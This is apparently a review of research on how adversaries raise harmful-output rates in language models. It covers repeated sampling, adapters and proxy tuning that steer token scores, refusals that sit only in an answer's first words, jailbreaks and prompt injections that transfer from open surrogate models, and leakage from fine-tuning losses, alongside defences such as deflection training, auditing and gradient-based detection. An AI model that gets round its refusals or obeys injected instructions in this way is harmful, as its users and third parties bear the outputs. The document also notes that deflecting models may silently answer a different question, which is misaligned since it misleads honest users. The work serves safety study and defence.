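Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, handle this by letting $p$ vary between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For large $N$, the share of requests that succeed at least once in $N$ tries is then roughly

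$$S(N) \approx 1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A small $\alpha$ means that many requests have a success probability close to zero, so extra tries help slowly.

In one of their simulations, $\alpha$ is 0.4 and $\beta$ is 4, which makes the average success rate 9.1%. If every request had exactly that rate, at least one of nine tries would succeed for 58% of requests, and at least one of 100 tries for practically all of them. When the rate varies between requests as simulated, nine tries are enough for 39% of requests, 100 for 74% and 1,000 for 89%. The simple formula overstates what repetition achieves whenever requests differ. Using 100 tries per request, the team predicted success rates at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler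 method.

### What repeated sampling has shown

No one appears to have trained an outside adapter on harmful data, run it against a closed model and published the results. The nearest evidence comes from researchers who sent a model the same harmful request many times without an adapter. Their results show how well a perfect scorer could do, since it would find a harmful answer whenever the sample contained one.

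Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five fairly small open models 313 harmful requests without using jailbreaks. The models had been trained to refuse such requests. The researchers first generated one answer per request by always choosing the most likely next token, then sampled 10,000 answers per request. Another model judged which answers were harmful.

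| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Four of the models look almost equally safe on the single-answer test but differ widely on the long test. These results support the idea that refusal training leaves models with some probability of complying.

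But 10,000 samples are over a thousand times more than the nine in the example. For 82% of the requests, Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful answer in 10,000 samples. For any one of these requests, this implies with 95% confidence that $p$ is below about 3 in 10,000, so nine candidates would include a harmful answer less than 0.3% of the time.

Mistakes by the judge could inflate the right-hand column, because small errors also accumulate. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would find a "harmful" answer for 63% of requests even if the model never gave one. Olmo-3-7B's figure is only 17.9%, so the judge's error rate on that model's answers must have been much lower than one in 10,000. If the error rate was similar for the other models, judging errors explain little of the rise for the two Llama models and Qwen2.5-7B.

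Sampling 10,000 answers to each of 313 requests takes more than three million answers per model. Angell and colleagues cut the cost with importance sampling. They altered a copy of the model so that it complied more often, sampled from the copy, and corrected for the alteration:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{altered}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

$h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model mentions penguins in one answer in 10,000, and an altered copy does so in one answer in 10. Each mention by the copy gets a weight of about 1/1,000. About 50 of 500 samples from the copy would mention penguins, and the weighted mentions give the correct estimate of one in 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model. Making the altered copy requires the model's weights, so a provider could check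 its own closed model this way, but a customer could not.

There is some evidence from closed models too. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic, asked how risk grows as a model receives more requests of the same kind. If request $i$ has probability $p_i$ of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one across $n$ different requests is

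$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

Much of this risk usually comes from the few requests with the largest $p_i$. The team found that the largest value to expect among $n$ requests, $Q(n)$, grows in a regular way:

$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-c}$$

The constants $C$ and $c$ come from a small test. For example, if the worst of 100 requests had a probability of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 had one in 10,000, the logarithm of the probability would have shrunk by a third. If it shrank by another third with each further tenfold increase in requests, the probability would be about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 requests and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

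When the team used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which is easy to compute but misses other ways of giving the same answer. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled at least 100 real answers to each of 10,000 requests. Their forecasts of the worst request's probability of producing a harmful answer were off by an average of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

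The study shows that closed models also have a small but measurable probability of giving harmful answers. It does not cover attackers who adjust their requests after a refusal. The Claude models it tested are also several generations old, so its rates are weak evidence about current ones.

### Changing the request instead of choosing the answer

An adapter that writes advice into the prompt is less constrained by the selection limit, because it can change $p$ itself. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Raising $p$ from one in 1,000 to one in five would increase the chance of success with nine candidates from 0.9% to 87%, far more than any improvement in scoring could achieve.

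However, refusals can also limit training. The advisors that Asawa and colleagues built learn by comparing the rewards of several pieces of advice. If the closed model refuses every time, all the rewards are equal and the advisor learns nothing. If each of eight pieces of advice had a one-in-1,000 chance of getting the model to comply, the model would refuse all eight 99.2% of the time.

Transfer between models matters for misuse because someone could in principle train an advisor on a weakly guarded model, where it succeeds often enough to learn, and then use it on a better guarded one. The second provider would not see the training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) raises a related concern, that malicious actors may use open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones.

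On harmless tasks, advisors transfer between models, even those from different companies. Those results are weak evidence about harmful tasks, because closed models aren't trained to resist advice on filling in a tax return. Refusal training differs between models, so advice that overcomes it in one model might not work on another. Transfer would help a harmful scorer even less. The scorer wouldn't need retraining, but the new model would still have to propose the harmful answer.

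### The open-weight alternative

Anyone with enough toxic text to train an adapter could instead use it to fine-tune an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Fine-tuning would change the model's own probabilities, so harmful answers could become the usual ones and no search would be needed. A closed model would add almost nothing for hateful or abusive text, which takes little skill to write.

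Current safeguards on open-weight models would not be much of an obstacle. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, that a small amount of further training can remove these safeguards within minutes. Many people would not have to do the training themselves. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in July 2026 Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, had more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored", which indicate that someone has removed the safeguards.

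Developers have had mixed results in making open weights harder to tamper with. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best methods for making a model unlearn dangerous knowledge withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Filtering out the knowledge before training works better. One team removed text about biological hazards from a model's original training data, which made the model over ten times more resistant to learning the subject later than methods applied after training did. Filtering would also limit an outside adapter, since a closed model can't supply facts it never learned.

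Few developers publish tests of how well their open models resist hostile fine-tuning. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) names OpenAI's gpt-oss as the only leading open-weight model known to have had such tests reported before release.

Those tests also give some idea of what a closed model can add. For *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025), OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity, but it still performed worse than o3, its closed model at the time. Both models are now old, but a gap remains. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* puts open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, citing the International AI Safety Report, and says the difference may matter in cybersecurity.

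The provider of a closed model also supplies the computers to run it. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. They expect well-resourced actors to account for most of the misuse of those models. Someone with a laptop and a toxic corpus would be limited to a smaller model, which would be enough for abuse but not for difficult technical work.

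Users of closed models give up privacy in exchange for capability and convenience. A closed model's provider can monitor how people use it and trace abuse to its source. Tse and colleagues note that a developer who releases a model's weights can no longer do either. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported that Anthropic had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. So some people try to misuse closed models despite the open alternatives, and providers catch at least some of them.

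An outside adapter would therefore make the most sense for someone who needs skills that only the best closed models have. Providers probably train their models hardest to refuse the most dangerous requests, and if so, the selection limit would be tightest for this person. The adapter would also have to distinguish correct technical answers from plausible wrong ones, which it would not learn from a corpus of toxic text.

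## How can token scores be used to steer a model?

An adapter that ranks finished sentences can only choose among those the closed model writes. Changing the model's token scores gives more control but requires more access. In *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models*, Hiranandani, Wu and colleagues (2025) note that many commercial models do not provide token logits, and argue that access to them would allow more powerful customisation than prompting. Most of the evidence on this method therefore comes from open models.

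### Borrowing a small model's tuning

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, introduced proxy tuning, which Xie and colleagues later made cheaper to train. The difference between the logits of the two small models, one tuned and one not, records what the tuning changed. Adding it to the large model's logits gives

$$s_{\text{final}} = s_{\text{large}} + \alpha\,(s_{\text{tuned}} - s_{\text{untuned}})$$

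where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. When $\alpha$ is 1, as in Liu and colleagues' main experiments, this is the same formula that Xie and colleagues use, with the terms in a different order.

Suppose someone wants British spelling from a large model that usually writes American English, and tunes the small model on British text. At one point in a sentence the choice is between "color" and "colour":

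| Next word | Large model | Small, untuned | Small, tuned | Offset | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| color | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| colour | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.7 | +1.5 | 2.5 |

The large model's probability of writing "colour" rises from 27% to 73%, although its weights have not changed and it was never trained on the British text.

Proxy tuning multiplies the large model's probability for each token by $p_{\text{tuned}}/p_{\text{untuned}}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. BBox-Adapter also multiplies probabilities by a factor, but it can only do so for the few sentences the closed model has already written. Proxy tuning adjusts the whole vocabulary, so a token that the large model would almost never choose can become the most likely. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, the small model had learned to put four hash signs before the final answer to a maths problem.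 With proxy tuning, the large models did so in at least 99.7% of their answers.

The method would match direct tuning exactly only if tuning changed the large model's logits in proportion to how it changed the small model's. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) states this condition for a harmless use of the same arithmetic, stopping a model from using knowledge of later events when someone tests its forecasts on past data. Because the condition may not hold, the paper also tries a cruder rule that bans the tokens on which the two small models differ most.

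Liu and colleagues steered untuned Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, using the 7-billion-parameter chat version as the tuned small model. These were the results for the largest model:

| Test | Small tuned model alone | Large, untuned | Large, proxy-tuned | Large, tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (open-ended instructions, win rate) | 82.5% | 3.7% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
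| GSM8K (maths) | 23.0% | 9.6% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
| ToxiGen (toxic outputs, lower is better) | 0.0% | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9% | 42.3% | 59.2% | 68.3% |
| TruthfulQA, written answers | 81.3% | 53.9% | 85.1% | 79.6% |

On average, proxy tuning closed 88% of the gap between the untuned and the directly tuned model, but it closed only about half the gap in maths and scored higher than direct tuning on written TruthfulQA answers. As in Xie and colleagues' experiments, much of the improvement came from the small tuned model, which did well alone on several tests. On programming tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model steered by a small code model did worse than the small code model alone, scoring 65.7% against 68.9% on one test and 42.8% against 53.6% on the other.

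In contrast to the ToxiGen result, BBox-Adapter, which chooses among a model's outputs, only halved the toxicity of another open model. The tests differed in set-up, but unlike a selector, proxy tuning could introduce a refusal where the untuned model would have continued the hateful text. On TruthfulQA, proxy tuning most promoted words from phrases such as "is a common myth" and "I cannot provide", so the small chat model's tendency to decline had passed to the large model through the token scores alone.

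The one test on a closed model was much more modest. GPT-3.5's interface returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and could not continue a partly written answer, so the team could steer only one token. They used multiple-choice questions about recent news, which can be answered with one letter, and accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%. The team had trained the small model on articles they retrieved for those same questions, an advantage a real user might not have.

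### One vector for every context

Cohen and colleagues dispense with the small models. They learn one number for each token in the vocabulary and add the same numbers at every step of every answer. Their starting point is the distribution that earns the highest average reward after a penalty for straying from the original model:

$$p^*(y|x) = \frac{p_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $p_0$ is the original model, $r$ is the reward for an answer, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty for straying from the original model. $Z(x)$ again makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula has the same form as BBox-Adapter's, with the reward divided by $\tau$ in place of the adapter's score.

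To produce this distribution one token at a time, the software would have to add a correction to each token's logit. The correction is the logarithm of the average value of $e^{r/\tau}$ over all the ways the original model might finish the answer after choosing that token. This average depends on the text so far.

For example, a model might have to complete "3 + 4 =" and "2 + 4 =", with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and $\tau$ equal to 1. The ideal corrections after "3 + 4 =" are 1 for "7" and 0 for "6", and these are reversed after "2 + 4 =". A single vector has to apply the same two corrections after both prompts. Averaging $e^{r/\tau}$ over the two sums gives 1.86 for each digit, and taking the logarithm makes both corrections 0.62. Adding the same number to both scores leaves the digits' relative probabilities unchanged, so the model is no better at either sum.

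One vector is enough only if the ideal correction splits into two parts:

$$\text{correction}(y,\text{context}) = \delta(y) + c(\text{context})$$

The first part is the logit bias. The second part is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax. Some preferences roughly fit this description. For example, after a finished solution to almost any problem, a token that ends the answer is useful, and a heading that begins a new exercise rarely is.

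To estimate the vector, the software samples many answers to each training question and marks them correct or wrong. It then picks random positions in those answers and records the token at each one. A token from a correct answer contributes one divided by the probability the model gave it, and a token from a wrong answer contributes zero. A token with a probability of 10% therefore counts ten times as much as one with a probability of 100%, to make up for appearing a tenth as often. The software averages these contributions, adds a small constant to avoid taking the logarithm of zero for unseen tokens, and takes logarithms. The values for rare tokens are unreliable because they are sampled only a few times.

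The gains were small. On the 5,000 test questions of MATH, a set of competition problems, the vector raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 30.3% to 33.1%. On GPQA it raised accuracy from 22.2% to 28.9%, but that test had only 45 questions, so the gain amounts to three more correct answers, and the margin of error is about 13 points either way. Random guessing among four choices would score 25%. Training with LoRA did better overall, but it adjusted roughly ten million numbers, while the vector has 128,000.

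A second experiment rewarded short answers. The vector shortened Llama's answers by 8% and Gemma-9B's by 5%, and made almost no difference to Qwen3-4B's. LoRA shortened Llama's answers by half.

Of the 5,739 tokens that appeared in the steered answers, the learned vector made 137 more likely, including the end-of-text marker, and the rest less likely. It suppressed openings such as "Question" and "Lesson", after which the model tended to drift into imitating a textbook page. It also suppressed first names such as "Alice", which tended to introduce invented details. It promoted the geometry label "AC" but suppressed "AE", probably because of chance patterns in the training problems.

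Cohen and colleagues prove a lower limit on the improvement in average reward:

$$\text{gain} \;\ge\; \frac{V}{R}\left(1-e^{-R/\tau}\right) - R\,\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{T}{8}}$$

$V$ is how much the reward varies between the original model's answers to the same question, $R$ is the range of the reward, $T$ is the answer's length in tokens, and $\varepsilon$ measures how far the single vector is from the ideal corrections, counting errors over the whole vocabulary at every point in the answer. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, $R$ is 1 and the first term cannot exceed 0.25. For an answer of 1,024 tokens, the second term is about 11.3 times $\varepsilon$, so the theorem guarantees an improvement only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.022. This condition is very strict, so the evidence for the method has to come from the experiments.

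A vector that changes token scores the same way in every context therefore works poorly for anything that depends on meaning. It cannot supply a fact, follow a conditional rule or tell one request from another. Lowering the score of "cannot" would affect a refusal and a warning that you cannot freeze mayonnaise equally. Changing token scores can still be dangerous because refusal training often concentrates its effect in a few places in an answer, instead of making refusals depend on meaning throughout.

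### Why refusals depend on the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call this pattern shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. The term describes training that changes a model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of an answer, just enough to start a basic refusal. The chat version of Llama-2-7B began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-7B's chat version began 96.7% of its answers with "I am unable".

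The first words of an answer strongly affect whether the rest is harmful. The team took versions of Llama and Gemma without refusal training and started their answers with a refusal. The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama, depending on the refusal's wording, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. A model trained on enough ordinary text can already continue an apology, so refusal training can succeed by teaching it to begin one.

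To see whether real training takes this shortcut, the team compared models before and after refusal training, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The divergence is zero when two models give every token the same probability, and it grows as the probabilities differ more. If the trained model begins with "Sorry" 99% of the time and the untrained one 30% of the time, and both otherwise begin with "Sure", the divergence at the first token is about 1.14. The team measured the divergence at each token position in harmful answers to the 330 requests. It was far higher over the first few tokens than later, so the trained and untrained models made similar predictions once a harmful answer had begun.

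Suppose a model is trained not to reveal how films end. Before training, it began half of its answers with the plot and gave away the ending in a fifth of those, so it spoiled the film in 10% of its answers. If training cuts the probability of that opening to one in 1,000 and changes nothing else, spoilers fall to 0.02% of answers. The model would look almost perfect in an ordinary test, even though all of the protection comes from the scores at one position.

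Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn more than how to start with a refusal. People who write example answers do not begin to comply and then refuse halfway through. When training rewards the model's own answers, a model that always starts with a refusal never produces the harmful beginnings that could lose it reward.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds an explanation based on gradients. The slope of the loss with respect to the target token's logit is that token's probability minus one. If the model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 5%, the slope is −0.95 and training changes the model a lot, but if it gives a later word 99%, the slope is −0.01 and training changes it very little. The paper's proof assumes that later words are nearly certain. In two Llama models without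 refusal training, the measured probabilities rose sharply after the first few words but levelled off at around 50%, so the proof explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

A small change to token scores in the right place can determine the course of a whole answer. Researchers have weakened refusals in open models by manipulating these scores.

How far the finding extends is less certain. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, considers the evidence compatible with shallow alignment in selected models and settings. It adds that locating refusal in a particular part of a model does not show that safety as a whole is "merely an appended filter". *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that models' internal signals at certain tokens separate harmful text from harmless text more clearly as an answer gets longer. This suggests that the signals can mark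 an answer as harmful even while the model continues writing it, and a defence could use them to stop the answer.

Training can also make refusals deeper. Qi and colleagues further trained the chat version of Llama-2-7B on examples of answers that start out harmful and then turn into refusals. In tests that began with part of a harmful answer, the share of harmful results fell from 42–57% to under 5%. The model's win rate on ordinary instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow, and trains a model to assess the request and write down a decision before it answers, so that safety depends on that decision instead of on the opening words of a refusal.

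### Deflecting instead of refusing

Someone who can alter the scores at every step can keep suppressing even a deeper refusal. Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Deflection*, therefore trained models to give a harmless answer instead of refusing. If asked how to steal from a museum, such a model would explain how museums protect their collections. This answer sounds cooperative and contains few of the words an attacker would suppress.

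The training data pair each harmful request with a safe answer $y^+$ and a harmful one $y^-$. Both begin in the same cooperative tone, so the model has to learn the difference in content. The loss for each pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(y^+|x) - \beta \log \pi(y^-|x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi(y^+|x)$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability for an answer, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are weights. If both answers are equally likely, the first term is 0.69, and it approaches zero as the safe answer becomes much the likelier of the two. The second term rewards the model for making the safe answer likely in absolute terms.

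The team tested three small open models on 520 harmful requests, using an attack that manipulates token scores to suppress refusals. Another model judged the answers. The table gives the attack's success rate:

| Model | Original | Deeper refusal training | Strategic Deflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 92.6% | 59.4% | 34.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 89.3% | Not tested | 8.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.7% | Not tested | 13.1% |

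The deeper refusal training in the table is Qi and colleagues' method, which the team rebuilt from the published code. When nobody interfered with the token scores, the deflecting models still refused 86% to 98% of harmful requests in plain words and gave harmful answers to at most 1.5%. Results on four short tests of general ability changed little.

The exact form of the loss mattered a great deal. With direct preference optimisation, a standard alternative, the attack still succeeded against Llama-3.2-3B 72.6% of the time. Direct preference optimisation rewards widening the gap between the two answers but has no separate term for making the safe answer likely, which may be why it left the model with no good answer to fall back on.

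These results are encouraging for models whose scores an attacker can reach, but the test favoured the defence. Rachidy and colleagues wrote the attack themselves, and it resembled the conditions they had trained the models for. They did not test an attacker who adapts to the defence. A third of the attacks on Llama-2-7B still worked, and no model in the test had more than seven billion parameters. Deflection can also mislead honest users, because if a legitimate question looks dangerous, the model may answer a different one without telling them.

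### Tilting scores to find bad behaviour

Developers can use the same arithmetic to test their own models. BLOOM, an existing auditing tool, starts with a short description of an unwanted behaviour. Its auditor model invents situations in which the behaviour might appear, chats with the model under test and scores the transcripts. Rare behaviours seldom appear in a limited number of chats, so *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) extends the tool by steering both models. The auditor revises its approach after seeing earlier transcript scores, and the software shifts the tested model's token scores towards the behaviour.

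The tilt needs no second model. The software runs the tested model twice at each step, once normally and once with an added instruction to show the behaviour, and combines the log-probabilities:

$$z = \log p_{\text{normal}} + \beta \log p_{\text{instructed}}$$

The study included a fixation on goblins, a real quirk of ChatGPT, as a harmless control. Suppose a model telling a bedtime story would normally write "dog" next with a probability of 99% and "goblin" with 1%, and the instruction changes these to 10% and 90%. With $\beta$ at 1, the tilted probability of "goblin" is 8%, and with $\beta$ at 2 it is 45%. The software also excludes any token that the normal model would hardly ever choose, because an auditor wants examples that could come up in real use.

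The full method found more of the unwanted behaviour than plain BLOOM in 30 of 32 combinations of four open models and eight behaviours, with the same computing budget. Plain BLOOM had the most trouble getting models to mention goblins, because the user must never raise the topic first. In the main test, on whether Qwen3.5-4B would encourage self-harm, the judge's average rating of how strongly the behaviour appeared rose from 51% to 100%. This does not mean that the model encourages self-harm in every conversation. The words in the answers that the full method found were at least as probable under the normal model as the words in those that plain BLOOM found.

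The study also suggests that steering is weaker when it ignores context. A fixed bias towards words related to the behaviour brought the average score to 64.7%, while the tilt alone, which adapts to the text so far, brought it to 99.5%. The fixed bias came from asking the model for relevant words, so a bias learned from rewards might have done better, though it would still have been the same in every context.

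Repeated sampling can find the same behaviours, but plain BLOOM needed between 11 and 898 samples, with a median of about 49, to match a single tilted answer. The choice of audit can also change which model a developer considers safer. Under plain BLOOM, Qwen3.5-4B looked safer than Llama-3.2-3B by more than 30 points on three behaviours, including dangerous medical advice, but the two looked equally unsafe under the stronger audit.

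The method shows that a model can produce a behaviour but does not estimate how often it occurs, because, unlike the importance sampling that Angell and colleagues used, it does not correct for the tilt. All four models were small, with about three to four billion parameters. The same judge selected and scored the transcripts, although a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ranked the methods in much the same order. The tilt weakens if the model refuses even when told to show the behaviour, which may be why Gemma-4-E4B never scored above 50% for encouraging self-harm.

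Skapars and Manino acknowledge that someone could use their tool to produce harmful text. They consider the added risk small because the tool needs the model's token probabilities, which text-only interfaces do not provide, and because people who want harmful text from open models already have simpler ways to get it.

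## Can gradients help against a model that reveals none?

A closed model's interface may return some token probabilities, but it returns no gradients. Sun and colleagues nevertheless warned that attackers could use gradient information from their adapter for jailbreaking. That gradient shows only how to raise the adapter's own score. An attacker would want to know how a change in a request affects the closed model's chance of refusing it, which is a different quantity.

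An attacker could also look beyond the adapter for the missing information, in an open surrogate model or in the figures a fine-tuning service reports during training.

### What the adapter's gradient describes

During training, the software computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the adapter's weights $\theta$. Leaving out the penalty on large scores, Sun and colleagues give it as

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{target}}\left[\nabla_\theta\, g(x,y)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{system}}\left[\nabla_\theta\, g(x,y)\right]$$

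A step against this gradient raises the scores of target answers and lowers the scores of answers that the closed model and the adapter produce together. The gradient does not contain the closed model's weights.

The gradient with respect to the text is no more revealing. For an adapter trained to favour rhyming recipes, it might show that "dough" would score well at the end of a line after one ending in "slow", but not how to get the closed model to write that line.

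The adapter's score does have one link to the closed model, the probability ratio that a perfect scorer would learn. In logarithms,

$$g(x,y) = \log p_{\text{data}}(y|x) - \log p_{\text{LLM}}(y|x) + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is an unknown number for each question. Suppose a question has two possible answers, which are equally common in the target data, and the closed model gives the first one 90% of the time. Leaving out $c(x)$, the scores would be −0.59 and 1.61. The gap of 2.2 reveals the closed model's nine-to-one preference, because $e^{2.2}$ is about 9.

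This information is of little use to an attacker, because the adapter learned it from the closed model's sampled answers, and anyone could find the same preference by asking the question a few dozen times. If every sample is a refusal, the samples don't distinguish a request the model almost answers from one it would never answer. Also, $c(x)$ is unknown, because adding any number to all the scores for one question leaves the ranking loss unchanged. A rise in the score when the question changes may therefore have nothing to do with the closed model.

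An experiment could show whether real adapters do better than this. Researchers would treat an open model as closed, train an adapter on its outputs, and then compare the adapter's gradient with the model's true gradient. They would need an untrained adapter and an adapter for a different model as controls. The warning would gain support if the trained adapter matched the true gradient clearly better than the controls did.

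### Borrowing an open model's gradients

A surrogate is a more plausible source, because it is a language model with its own refusals and anyone can compute its gradients. These gradients are exact for the surrogate but help against a closed model only if the two models share weaknesses.

In 2023, Zou and colleagues found that text they had optimised on open models sometimes jailbroke closed ones too (Sheta and Masoudi, 2026, *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*). Their study may be one of the unnamed "prior works" mentioned in the BBox-Adapter warning.

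Such transfer is much less reliable against models from 2025. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, optimised text on the small open model Qwen3-4B and tried it on seven others. They studied prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material such as an email, and an AI agent that reads the email follows them. The table shows how often the agent carried out the hidden instruction:

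| Model | Text optimised for one task | Text optimised for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the surrogate) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The test favoured transfer because the team chose cases in which the text had worked on the surrogate, but the text still mostly failed outside the Qwen family. The results are weaker evidence about jailbreaking, because ignoring a stranger's instruction in an email is different from refusing a user's request.

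The gradients may not have helped much even on the surrogate. In a smaller test, Hofer and colleagues replaced the gradient's suggestions with random ones, and the success rate was about 33%, compared with 25% for the gradient. A method that used only the target's replies did about twice as well as the gradient method on Qwen3-4B, but it succeeded less than 5% of the time on GPT-5. The team attributes the gradient method's weak results to its instability under a reasonable computing budget, so a much larger budget might change the comparison.

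*LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) reports that established transfer methods for bypassing refusals all failed on GPT-5, while its own newer method succeeded on 18.67% of requests. Strong refusal training has therefore not stopped transfer attacks, and a provider cannot assume that a model that resists older attacks will resist newer ones.

### When weaknesses carry over

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied what makes two models share weaknesses. They ran an existing collection of 10,329 jailbreak attempts on 20 open models and sampled ten answers to each. They also measured how similarly each pair of models represented 10,000 harmless prompts.

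Inside a model, each prompt becomes a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in space. The team found each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours in both models and calculated the overlap:

$$m = \frac{|G_1 \cap G_2|}{|G_1 \cup G_2|}$$

$G_1$ and $G_2$ are the sets of neighbour pairs in the two models. With three neighbours instead of 100, one model might place a prompt about a bread recipe nearest to prompts about cake, pizza and yeast, and the other nearest to those about cake, pizza and flour. The models share two of the four distinct neighbours, so the overlap for that prompt is 0.5.

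The more similar two models were, the better an attempt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No very similar pair showed weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. The pattern was clearer among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Making one model imitate another's answers to harmless questions also increased the transfer of weaknesses between them. This is better evidence than the correlation alone that similarity causes transfer, because the researchers changed the similarity themselves.

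An outsider cannot calculate this overlap for a closed model, because it depends on the model's internal numbers. An attacker would have to test surrogates by trial and error, and an update to the closed model may spoil a good match. *Snare* (2026), a paper on defending against optimised text, found that such text transferred much less well between a model and a LoRA-adapted version of it, though the paper did not test updates to closed models.

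### What a fine-tuning service reports

Many fine-tuning services report the training loss so that customers can see whether training is working. Unlike a surrogate's gradients, this number comes from the closed model itself. However, it gives only the value of the loss at one point, while a gradient would show which changes would lower it.

Li and colleagues report in their survey that researchers showed that the losses reported during fine-tuning leak enough information to help attack closed Gemini models. They add that Google responded by restricting the fine-tuning service's settings, which also made the service less useful to honest customers. The leak exists only where a provider offers fine-tuning and reports the loss in enough detail. Token probabilities are a more direct source of similar information where an interface returns them.

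### Using gradients to catch harmful prompts

*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses gradients for defense, to detect harmful prompts. It pairs each prompt with the answer "Sure" and computes how an open model's weights would have to change to make that answer more likely. For a harmful prompt, the change would work against the model's refusal training. The team found that, on certain weights, harmful prompts produced gradients that resembled one another and differed from those of harmless prompts.

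The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two gradients $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two gradients is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The sizes of the gradients don't affect it.

To find the relevant weights, the team used just two harmful prompts and two harmless ones (requests for a cake recipe and a story about pets). They divided the gradients of Llama-2-7B's chat version into about 2.5 million rows and columns. They used the harmful prompts' average gradient as a reference and kept the rows and columns where harmful prompts matched it much better than harmless ones did, about 8% of the total. The detector scores a new prompt by its gradient's average similarity to the reference on these rows and columns, and flags the prompt if the score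 is above a cut-off.

The team tested the detector on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, and on XSTest, which checks whether a detector mistakes harmless prompts for harmful ones. Each cell of the table gives the share of harmful prompts caught, then the share of flags that were correct.

| Detector | ToxicChat | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| GradSafe, using Llama-2 | 66.7% / 75.3% | 95.0% / 85.6% |
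| Llama-2, asked whether the prompt is safe | 82.2% / 24.1% | 99.0% / 50.9% |
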